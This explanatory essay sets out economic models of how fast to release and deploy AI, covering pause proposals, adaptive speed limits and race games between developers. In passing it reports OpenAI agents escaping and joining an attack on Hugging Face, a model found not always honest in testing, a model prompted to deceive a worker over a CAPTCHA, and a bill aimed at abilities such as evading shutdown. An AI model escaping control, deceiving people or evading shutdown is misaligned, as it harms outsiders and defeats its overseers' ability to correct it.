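In his model, a developer's product has a state, *z*, which combines its technical quality and its reputation. The state changes randomly, and only the developer can observe it. The developer can make a cheap, easily reversed "patch", such as further training or a price change, or a "pivot", such as replacing the base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

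Both actions have a fixed cost, so the developer does not respond to every small change. It waits while *z* is between two triggers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. When *z* falls to the lower trigger, the developer makes a patch and moves it to a target $z_1^*$. When *z* rises to the upper trigger, the developer makes a pivot and moves it to another target, $z_2^*$. If *V* is the value of the product in each state and the two actions cost $K_1$ and $K_2$, the triggers satisfy

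$$V(\beta_1) = V(z_1^*) - K_1, \qquad V(\beta_2) = V(z_2^*) - K_2$$

At each trigger, the developer's gain from acting exactly equals the cost of acting. In standard cases, higher fixed costs move the triggers further apart, so the developer acts less often and makes larger changes when it does.

The developer also controls how often it publishes test results. Buhai shows that if it publicly announces short periods of silence near the triggers, it will act exactly when *z* reaches them instead of choosing at random whether to act. Customers adopt the product once their estimate of *z* reaches a cut-off, *α*. In a simple case, adopting at an estimate of *m* is worth *m* − *p*, where *p* is the price, and the estimate drifts towards a long-run level $\bar m$ at rate *κ*. With interest rate *r*, the cut-off is

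$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa \bar m + rp}{\kappa + r}$$

If $\bar m$ is 10, *p* is 4, *κ* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.1, the cut-off is 8.8. Customers would gain from adopting at any estimate above 4, but they wait because the product is improving. This assumes the benefit depends on the product's quality on the day they adopt. The assumption fits someone who downloads a fixed set of weights better than a user of a hosted model, who usually gets later improvements anyway.

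Buhai then considers a company in debt, which may put off an expensive pivot because part of the benefit would go to its lenders. If the company defaults, the new owner can make the change at some cost. Buhai proves that debt can reduce the company's total value by at most the present value of the larger of the two costs of making a change after a takeover. If that cost is 100 and the company will default in five years, the limit is about 78 at an interest rate of 5%. If a new owner could make patches for free and the company is in no danger of default, debt should not affect their timing.

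Several of the model's assumptions are hard to accept. Outsiders can see when a developer has stopped publishing and know its rule for doing so, but real companies seldom announce such rules. The equations also put both targets between the two triggers, so a pivot lowers *z* even though customers want it to be high, which is an odd way to describe a major release that improves the product. The developer also has no rivals, although competition probably influences release dates a great deal.

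In Buhai's model, a release is hard to reverse if changing the product afterwards would be expensive for its owner. This is a narrower meaning than in the choice between hosting and open weights, because it leaves out harm to other people and copies that nobody can recall. The model therefore can't be used to calculate the premium of 40.

Buhai lists five predictions:

- Companies publish fewer and less varied results just before a major release.
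- Performance settles around two levels, one after patches and another after major releases.
- Debt does not affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse.
- Patches cluster after a major release, not before it.
- A deeper silence before a release leads to a sharper jump in adoption.

He explains how to test each prediction with companies' release notes and published evaluations, but leaves the testing to later work. Some of the predictions would be weak evidence even if they held. For example, patches would cluster after a major release under almost any theory, because new products have faults. The prediction that borrowing affects major releases but not small updates is more distinctive.

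The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not easily fit Buhai's model, in which the developer always knows the exact state of its product and so learns nothing from testing it or watching people use it. OpenAI planned to release Astra, but cancelled after learning from its tests that Astra was less reliable than its predecessor.

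## How fast to deploy AI

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, concerned a single model. Governments face the question of how quickly the whole economy should adopt AI while people are still learning what harm it does. Slower adoption delays the benefits but reduces the risk of spreading harm that nobody can undo.

### The 2023 pause letter

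In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that developers followed them. If developers did not agree to the pause quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

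The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause could apply, for example, to training runs above a certain amount of compute, and would not cover other AI research or products already on the market. The precedent was recombinant DNA research, where biologists halted some experiments in the 1970s and a 1975 conference at Asilomar agreed on rules for continuing safely. The institute acknowledged that the oversight it wanted would take longer than six months to set up, but hoped that a pause would build political support for it.

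The companies kept training larger models. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, June 2026) said the letter seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. That judgement may already need revising, because OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A good outcome is also weak evidence that a risk was worth taking, because even a gamble with a 20% chance of disaster usually turns out well.

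Whether slowing AI deployment is worthwhile depends largely on how people learn about the harms. Three economic models lead to different recommendations because in one model, evidence comes with time, in another it comes from use, and in the third it comes from both.

### When evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Let *μ* be the probability that it will. If so, the disaster arrives at a random moment, at an average rate of *λ* per year. As long as nothing happens, people become more optimistic:

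$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

In their example, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average. *μ* falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster, and to 3.3% after 40.

When a disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology has a probability *η* of being unable to go back. A sector that is stuck suffers damage for ever. Let $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ be the quality of the old and new technologies, $g_O$ and $g_N$ their growth rates, and *ρ* the discount rate. A sector produces $Q_O$ with the old technology and $\alpha Q_N$ with the new one, and the damage in sector *i* would be $d_i Q_N$ a year. The sector should switch once

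$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho - g_O} + \frac{(d_i - \alpha)Q_N}{\rho - g_N}\right]$$

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology today. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster occurs and traps the sector, and the brackets contain the present value of what the sector would then lose. Sectors where the damage would be small should switch first. The others should wait until *μ* has fallen or the new technology is much better than the old one. Waiting has a quasi-option value here, as it did in Hells Canyon, because the information arrives whether or not anyone commits.

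Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the old technology grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half of the sectors would be stuck, and damages range from one to five times output. The two technologies start out equally good. Their formula gives the following shares of sectors that should have switched:

| Years from the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
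|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | less than 1% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology spreads a little sooner at first, because it becomes useful sooner. After about 22 years it falls behind, and it takes almost 60 years to reach every sector, compared with a little over 40 for the slower one.

Where a technology's damage would exceed its output, faster growth is a reason to switch to it later, even though growth makes the technology more valuable. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a sector that is stuck with a fast-growing technology loses more every year. Rapid growth also reduces the loss from delay, because most of the benefits lie far in the future and a planner who starts a few years late still receives nearly all of them. If growth came close to the discount rate, almost no sector should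 switch. Where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth is a reason to switch earlier.

Some of the slowness comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, but even if it started 20% better, the slower-growing version would take about 35 years to reach every sector. The speed of learning matters more. If a disaster would arrive after an average of 5 years instead of 20, full adoption would take about 21 years.

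With the numbers in the example, six quiet months lower the probability of disaster only from 20% to about 19.6%. A short pause therefore helps very little if people only wait for news. The letter's case depended on what experts would do during the pause.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using the technology could correct this if it differed by sector. A uniform tax would slow everyone down, but the firms that could do the most damage might still adopt first. For example, a social media company could profit from disinformation that could be disastrous for democracy. If the government cannot set a separate tax for each sector, it can keep the technology out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

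### When evidence comes from use

In the model above, a disaster becomes apparent at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology, even if none do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, calls this "lab learning" and doubts that it works for many of AI's possible harms.

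Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, uses schools as an example. A laboratory study might show that AI makes it harder to assess students, which could discourage them from working. It would not show how teaching changes over several years as schools and students adjust, and some of those changes could be good. If people can discover a harm only by using AI, delaying deployment postpones the discovery as well as the benefits.

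His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses the share *x* of possible uses to allow. Each unit of use brings a benefit *b* per period, and also does damage *d* if AI is harmful, which has probability *μ*. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals *x*. The planner then decides how much use to allow in the second period, which she discounts by a factor *δ*.

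Let the benefit be 1, the damage 3, the probability of harm 0.3 and the discount factor 0.9. A unit of use is worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 on average, so a planner who expected no evidence would allow full use in both periods, for a total of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Suppose that she can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. If she sees no harm in the first period, she allows full use in the second. This pays 1 if AI is safe and loses 2 if it is harmful but nobody noticed. The expected value is

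$$0.1x + 0.9\,[\,0.7 \times 1 - 0.3(1-x) \times 2\,] = 0.09 + 0.64x$$

This rises with *x*, so she should allow full use at once. Early use brings a small direct benefit and reveals the harm in time to avoid the second-period loss.

If she cannot withdraw AI, discovering the harm only stops further growth. The share *x* that is already in use goes on losing 2 per unit in the second period, which takes another 0.54*x*² from the expected value:

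$$0.09 + 0.64x - 0.54x^2$$

This is highest when *x* is 0.64/1.08, or about 59%. She wants enough use to find the harm but does not want to be stuck with all of it.

Now suppose instead that the evidence comes from laboratory work, which has a 50% chance of revealing any harm by the second period, however much AI people use. If adoption is still irreversible, the expected value is

$$0.1x + 0.9\,[\,0.7 - 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 2x\,] = 0.36 - 0.17x$$

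This falls as *x* rises, so she should allow no use until the results are in. If the laboratory had less than about a 19% chance of revealing the harm, full use at once would be better.

| Source of evidence | Can people undo adoption? | Best first-period use | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 100% | 0.19 |
| Use | Yes | 100% | 0.73 |
| Use | No | 59% | 0.28 |
| Laboratory, 50% chance | Yes | 100% | 0.46 |
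| Laboratory, 50% chance | No | 0% | 0.36 |

The same benefits, damages and probabilities can therefore justify full use, partial use or none. When evidence comes from use, being able to withdraw AI raises the expected value from 0.28 to 0.73, so a government might gain more from making adoption easier to undo than from choosing exactly the right speed.

In general, if adoption is reversible and evidence comes from use, the planner should allow full use whenever

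$$\mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d + \delta b}$$

In the example this limit is about 0.49. Without any prospect of learning it would be *b*/*d*, or 0.33, so even a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good may want to try it. If adoption is irreversible and the planner would allow full use when no harm appears, the best first-period share is

$$x^* = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b - \mu d}{2\delta\mu(d-b)}$$

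up to a maximum of 1. The January 2024 draft prints both formulas differently, but these are the ones that follow from its assumptions.

Preparing for harm can also justify faster adoption. If better cybersecurity or support for displaced workers cut the damage from 3 to 2, the planner should allow full use immediately, even though she could never withdraw it.

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause. That is a fair standard for the 2023 letter, which comes closer to meeting it than Gans allows. He describes the proposal as a pause on AI adoption, but it would have stopped only the training of more powerful models. People would have kept using GPT-4 and discovering its effects, though they would have learned much less about abilities that only later models had.

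The assumption that discovery rises in proportion to use also favours a large rollout. If allowing 10% of uses had a 90% chance of revealing the harm, starting at 10% would be worth about 0.54 even with irreversible adoption, nearly twice as much as the best choice in the original example. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), a later article by Gans, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

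### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general argument against waiting for proof of safety in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a response to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Critics of nuclear power wanted guarantees first, and he thought this rule would prevent people from doing anything new, because "without error there is no learning". The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and later ones become safer because people correct the faults, so the same rule would have ruled out the steam engine.

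Anticipation means preventing harms in advance, while resilience is the ability to recover from harms nobody foresaw. Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience requires less foresight, but it needs wealth, knowledge and capable organisations, which a society builds partly by taking risks.

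AEI, an American think tank, argues that people cannot separate progress in AI safety from progress in AI itself, and that open-source models are essential because they expose parts of the system to risk. The second claim is doubtful, because trial and error works when people can correct the error, and nobody can recall open weights after discovering a dangerous ability.

Wildavsky himself took a more careful position. He wanted to balance anticipation with resilience and recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms. He also thought resilience depended on variety, and wrote that he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry. This is a reason for caution about AI, since one widely used model could bring the same fault to many industries at once. His argument for resilience is also much weaker for harms that leave no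 second chance.

### Where AI's harms have come to light

Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman partly over the factual question of whether people can find AI's harms without widespread use. The record so far is mixed.

Tests and laboratory work have revealed several dangerous abilities in AI models. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers who showed in 2022 that a drug-design model could also generate new biochemical weapons. It also cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which described how people could prompt the model to trick a worker into solving a CAPTCHA. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest, and the company did not release it.

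Other problems appeared only when people used a model. OpenAI's tests of its model for long tasks missed failures that appeared when its own staff used it on a limited basis. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute cited a news report about a person who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. A developer might have found that danger with better tests, so a harm that first appears in use may still have been detectable earlier.

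The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits neither category well, because it harmed outsiders before any public release. A pause on deployment alone would therefore not have prevented it. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

Gans's strongest examples are effects on society, such as job losses, misinformation and changes in education. These depend on how many people use AI and how everyone else responds, so no test of a model can measure them fully. But a region or a group of schools can try AI first, and we would learn something about wider use from the results.

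These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the right speed depends on the harm in question. Delaying a model to test its hacking ability can produce useful evidence, but a delay probably won't show how the model will affect employment unless someone uses the time to run a trial.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm chooses the level to which it develops or deploys a technology, and can raise that level but never lower it. Evidence accumulates as the level rises and as time passes. The two kinds of learning can also interact, since a side effect may become visible only when a technology has been widely used for long enough.

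The worked example shows how this changes the answer. Suppose that adoption is irreversible and the planner can learn both from use and from the laboratory, with independent chances of discovery. The expected value is then

$$0.36 + 0.1x - 0.27x^2$$

which is highest at about 19%. This is less than the 59% that is best with evidence from use alone, because the laboratory may find the harm anyway. It is more than zero because a little use brings some benefit and adds to the evidence.

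A government usually has to influence a firm that controls the technology, and that firm may know more than the government does and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator forbids the firm to take the technology further than she would if she controlled it and had only her own information. The firm can go more slowly, and the limit changes as evidence arrives. In the example, she would cap use at 19% in the first period, then lift the cap in the second if nobody had found any harm and otherwise leave it at 19%.

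Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy robust if it gives society the best possible worst-case outcome. The worst case covers every way the firm might learn, provided it knows at least as much as the regulator. It also covers every preference in a family where the firm gives more weight to gains, or less weight to losses, than society does.

The proof first establishes an upper limit on what any policy can guarantee. The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no policy can do better for society than the regulator's own plan. So no policy can guarantee a better result than that plan would give in this case.

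It then has to show that the speed limit never does worse than this plan. A firm that always goes as fast as the limit allows follows the plan exactly. The difficult case is a firm that holds back, because society might lose benefits. But a firm that cares less about harm than society does will hold back only if it has a good reason to. Let *V* be society's expected payoff and *U* the firm's, and compare a lower level of the technology with a higher one. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that

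$$V_{\text{low}} - V_{\text{high}} \ge \frac{1}{g'(0)}\,(U_{\text{low}} - U_{\text{high}})$$

where *g* converts society's payoff into the firm's, and *g*′(0) is its slope just above zero. If the right side is positive, so is the left, so whenever the firm gains by holding back, society gains too.

Suppose society gains 10 from expanding a safe technology and loses 10 from expanding a dangerous one, while the firm gains 20 or loses 10. The firm holds back only if the probability that the technology is safe is below one third, but society would prefer it to hold back whenever that probability is below one half. So whenever the firm holds back, society would also want it to if society knew what the firm knows. A firm may also hold back now in order to use later evidence, so the rest of the proof extends the argument to many periods, working backwards from the last.

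The regulator needs a robust policy that she will not want to abandon later. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no replacement for the rest of it would do at least as well for society with every possible firm and better with some. They prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only robust policy with this property if the technology has a finite number of levels.

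Every robust policy must impose the same limit and must not penalise a firm for reaching it. Such a policy could still include payments, such as a refund for firms that expand to the limit. But the refund would encourage a firm with worrying private evidence to keep expanding. When the time came, the regulator would do better to withdraw it, so firms could not rely on her promise. Koh and Sanguanmoo work backwards from the last period, eliminating all such payments until only the limit remains.

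The result depends on strong assumptions. The regulator must be able to observe and cap the technology's scale, although it isn't obvious whether scale should mean compute, number of users or the tasks that AI may do without supervision. She also has to learn what the firm's expansion reveals to the public, and to know how much society would gain or lose. The model has only one firm, so it leaves out competition between developers. It also assumes that the technology is either good or bad, and that expansion is completely irreversible. Complete irreversibility fits open weights much better than a hosted chatbot.

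The model also does not specify what the limit should be. To set it, the regulator would need the same uncertain estimates of harm and learning on which Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them.

They do show how to include another reason for going slowly, the time it gives people to make the technology safer. In this version, a dangerous technology may become safe as laws and safety research catch up, but this happens more slowly at larger scales. A speed limit is still the best policy under these assumptions.

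### Pilots inside firms

A firm considering AI for its own work faces a smaller version of the problem. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying AI now, running a limited pilot and waiting. Tewari works at an investment firm that specialises in AI.

A firm that deploys AI now starts earning from it immediately, but it must pay a large integration cost, and the system's design may capture only part of later improvements in AI. Waiting lets the firm see how good the technology becomes. A pilot costs money without earning any, but the firm learns how to use AI well and can still decide not to deploy.

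Let *k* be the firm's skill at using AI, *M* the quality of next period's technology, and *I* the cost of deployment. The firm's surplus from using AI is *kM*, in suitable units. If a pilot costs *p* and raises skill by *ℓ*, it is better than waiting when

$$p \le \delta\,E\big[\max\{(k+\ell)M - I,\,0\} - \max\{kM - I,\,0\}\big]$$

The right side is how much the extra skill raises the value of the later decision. A pilot that produces an impressive demonstration but no lasting skill is therefore worth almost nothing.

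In one of Tewari's invented examples, the technology has a quality of 1 now and an expected quality of 1.8 next period. If the deployed system would capture 20% of the improvement, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting is worth 0.014, and a pilot is worth 0.117 after its cost of 0.12. The pilot would still be better than waiting if it cost up to about 0.22. If the system would capture 80% of the improvement, deploying now is the best choice, worth 0.358. Deploying now and running a pilot are worth the same when the system would capture about 48%.

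Faster progress can delay commitment here too. If the expected quality rises to 2.4 and the system captures 20% of the improvement, the value of deploying rises only to 0.016, while the value of the pilot jumps to 0.726. Tewari's firm delays because it fears being stuck with something obsolete, whereas the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model fears being stuck with something harmful.

The model leaves out harm to anyone outside the firm, so it can't show how fast society should deploy AI. But it suggests that some companies would choose a gradual rollout for their own reasons. Tewari notes that competition could change that, because a firm that waits may lose customers.

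### Proposed pauses and bans

On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with stricter measures than the 2023 letter proposed. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later shelved, on the same day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI.

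Under Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the pause would last until a new federal agency was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face dissolution, which the Act's summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

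The pause has no fixed length, unlike the six-month pause in the 2023 letter. It would end when an institution was ready, which makes sense if the purpose is to become able to limit harm. In Gans's example, reducing the damage from 3 to 2 was enough to justify full adoption. But an agency could be ready before anyone had learned much about the risks, or Congress could delay it for years after the evidence had become reassuring. The pause would also be more useful if the law funded research during it, because both models with laboratory learning depend on someone finding the evidence.

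The agency could provide part of what Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator needs, since it could see how far each developer had gone. Unlike their speed limit, the permanent ban sets a maximum that no evidence could raise unless Congress changed the law. In their model, a permanent ban would make sense only if further evidence could never justify going on. Supporters of a ban can reply that nobody can test a superintelligent system safely, so convincing evidence would come too late.

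The definition in the summary is also broad. It covers systems that match human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some existing systems might qualify. Banning them would take away a technology that people already use, a loss that the models of gradual adoption don't include.

Sanders's office argues that the bill would hold companies to their own promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind, and Meta and OpenAI later made similar statements. According to the announcement, none of them had taken meaningful steps to act on these commitments. That overstated OpenAI's inaction, since it had paused some of its training in August, though only after its agents had escaped.

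Sanders had already introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Officials can see a building site more easily than a training run, so this limit would be fairly simple to enforce. But it is a crude way to control risk, because developers could go on training and releasing models with the chips they had, and safety researchers would also find compute harder to get.

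Other proposals are closer to the economic models. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend a two-step policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a model immediately or must test it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator uses the results to allow the release or withdraw the model. They find that taxes on harm are not enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes. The policy relies on tests that resemble real use, so it would work better for assessing a model's hacking ability than its effects on employment.

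*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that governments normally review and update their rules as they learn, but plan separately for extreme risks. The speed of deployment can then depend on the possible harm. For example, a government could let schools and offices adopt AI and correct problems as they appear, but require strong evidence before anyone trains or releases a system that might cause a catastrophe.

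Some company leaders have said they would support slowing down if others did too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes two of them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. In February, Dario Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did the same.

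## The race to AGI

If only one developer waits, it gains time to learn about the risks, but a rival may use that time to overtake it. Waiting is therefore worth less to that developer than it was to the planner in Hells Canyon, who had no competitors.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economic and military tasks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a more powerful system that performs all human cognitive tasks at superhuman speed and lets whoever deploys it first dominate everyone else.

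### Waiting when a rival may act first

Economists study such races with option games, which combine real options with game theory. In *R&D Option Strategies*, Smit and Trigeorgis describe a trade-off between the flexibility a firm keeps by waiting and the strategic advantage it gains by committing early.

In Dixit and Pindyck's factory example, investing now was worth 600 and waiting a year was worth 773. If there is more than about a 22% chance that a rival will build first during that year and take the whole market, waiting is worth less than 600 and the firm should invest now. The rival can make the same calculation, so each firm has a reason to move just before the other. In the simplest models, each plans to invest earlier and earlier until being first is worth no more than being second.

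Rivals sometimes delay together instead. Helen Weeds showed this in 2002 for firms competing for a patent, and Kuno Huisman and Peter Kort examined the same tension between preemption and delay in 2003. Suppose two firms can each spend 40 to start a research project, and only one can win the prize. The prize is worth 100 today, and next year it will be worth either 200 or nothing, with equal odds. A firm that could start now and win before its rival reacted would gain 60. But if the rival would follow at once, each firm would have an even chance of winning, and starting would be worth only 10. If both wait, they will start next year only if the prize is worth 200, so waiting is worth 30 to each.

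In this case, neither firm wants to start the race, because starting brings no lead. Weeds compared such rivals to marathon runners who pace one another and put off the sprint. Smit and Trigeorgis add that firms can keep more of the value of waiting by doing the research jointly, which removes the pressure to invest early.

### A catastrophe that everyone shares

Tan, who first published the model in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026, considers a race in which one side's mistake would harm both. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *π* the probability that it is safe, *D* the loss to each side if it is not, and *I* the cost of deploying it. The side that deploys second gets a share *S* of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are

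$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both. A player who expects its rival to deploy compares *L* with *F*, so this term drops out. The player should deploy first once *V* exceeds

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}$$

which does not depend on *D* at all. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect".

Take an invented example with a prize of 100, a 10% chance of catastrophe whoever deploys, and a cost of 1,000 to each side if it happens. Leaving out the cost of deployment, the two choices are worth:

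- Deploy first: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10
- Wait while the rival deploys: −0.1 × 1,000 = −100

Deploying is better than waiting by 90, although both sides would prefer that nobody deployed. If a catastrophe were worth −10,000, deploying would be worth −910 and waiting −1,000, so the gap would still be 90.

A player with no rival would deploy only if *L* were positive, and a planner who cared about both sides would count the catastrophe twice. If deployment itself costs 9, Tan's formulas give these minimum values for the prize:

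| Cost of catastrophe to each side | To deploy before a rival | To deploy with no rival | To benefit both sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 121 | 232 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,121 | 2,232 |

Tan calls the range between the first two thresholds the "suicide region", because a player in it deploys even though it expects to lose. A worse catastrophe widens this range. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back.

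The danger can speed up the race if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. Suppose a developer expects a 10% chance of catastrophe if it deploys and 15% if its rival does. Deploying first is then better by 140 if the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, and by 590 if the loss is 10,000. Tan calls the extra amount a "saviour premium".

### When the danger does not cancel

The cancellation holds only if the chance of catastrophe is the same whether or not a player waits. If waiting reduces that chance, a large enough catastrophe does deter the player from deploying. For example, if waiting lowered the chance from 10% to 5% and a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, waiting would be worth −50 and deploying −10, so the player should still deploy. With a loss of 10,000, waiting would be worth −500 and deploying −910, so the player should wait. The two options are equal at a loss of 1,800.

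Waiting might reduce the risk because the rival is more careful, or because the rival may also wait. A 50% chance that nobody deploys has the same effect as halving the risk.

Extra time could also make AGI safer. Tan assumes that the probability of safety rises with the years of safety research, *τ*, according to *π* = 1 − *e*^(−*λτ*). If ten years of research had reduced the chance of catastrophe to 10%, another three would halve it. But the calculation compares the leader and the follower at the same date, so it leaves out what either could gain from those three years. Each side gets this benefit only if the other doesn't deploy in the meantime.

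Tan also describes the value of AGI as changing randomly over time, as other real options models do, but acknowledges that this randomness doesn't affect the thresholds. So the model shows why a player might prefer leading to following, but not what waiting for more information would be worth.

### When both sides can hold back

Abraham and her colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, allow for mutual restraint. In their model, two countries each choose careful or accelerated development, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. Both countries bear an expected cost *c* unless both are careful.

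Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − *x*. Mutual care is therefore stable if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) < c$$

Let *A* be 100, *B* be 0 and *x* be 0.2. The left side is then 30.

| Choices | Payoffs if the danger is 20 | Payoffs if the danger is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| One accelerates | 60 for it, 0 for the other | 30 for it, −30 for the other |
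| Both accelerate | 30 each | 0 each |

With a danger of 20, the race is a prisoner's dilemma: each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. With a danger of 50, it is a coordination game, in which a country should be careful if it expects the other to be careful, and accelerate if it expects the other to accelerate. Being careful is the better response to a careful rival whenever the danger exceeds the gain from accelerating, which is never more than half of the full first-mover advantage, *A* − *B*.

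The expected danger in the example for Tan's model is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so mutual restraint would easily be stable here. The models differ in what happens to a country that holds back. In Tan's model, the rival deploys anyway, so the country still suffers the danger. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the rival may hold back too, and then neither suffers it. If a country is certain that its rival will accelerate, *c* cancels in their model as well. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while Tan models a race already under way.

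So a country has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. From the payoffs above, care is the better choice if this probability exceeds

$$\frac{(0.5-x)(A-B)}{c}$$

Trust must be above 60% with a danger of 50, but 30% is enough with a danger of 100. The countries need less trust when the shared danger is greater, which is nearly the opposite of Tan's conclusion.

The result depends on careful development being safe, since careful countries in the model face no catastrophic cost. Abraham and colleagues also assume that the countries agree about the size of the danger. If one government puts it at 20 and the other at 50, the first will accelerate, and the second will too if it knows this.

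They also consider many rounds of development, with AGI possibly arriving in any of them. Let *p* be the probability that it does not arrive in a given round. Until it does, each country earns *C* per round if both are careful, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If countries choose a strategy and keep to it, mutual care is stable when

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[(0.5-x)(A-B) - c\big] < C - F$$

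With a danger of 20, the term in square brackets is 10. Careful development then has to earn more than 2.5 extra per round if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each round, and more than 10 extra if the chance is 50%. That will be difficult if the faster developer has the better product to sell. Countries can also threaten to accelerate if their rivals do, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

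Other analysts also argue that the race is a problem of trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence, such as that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, also imply a danger of war and loss of control. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, calculates when a country would refrain from building superintelligence if its rival did too. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough for the country to refrain. A commenter objected that some leaders may value winning much more, for example because they hope AI will greatly extend their lives.

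### Liability and sharing the prize

Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make the deployer risk money that its rival does not. A developer would deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying, and would lose the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit should be 2*D*, the combined loss to both sides. In the example, a deposit of 2,000 would make deploying worth −210, which is worse than the −100 from waiting.

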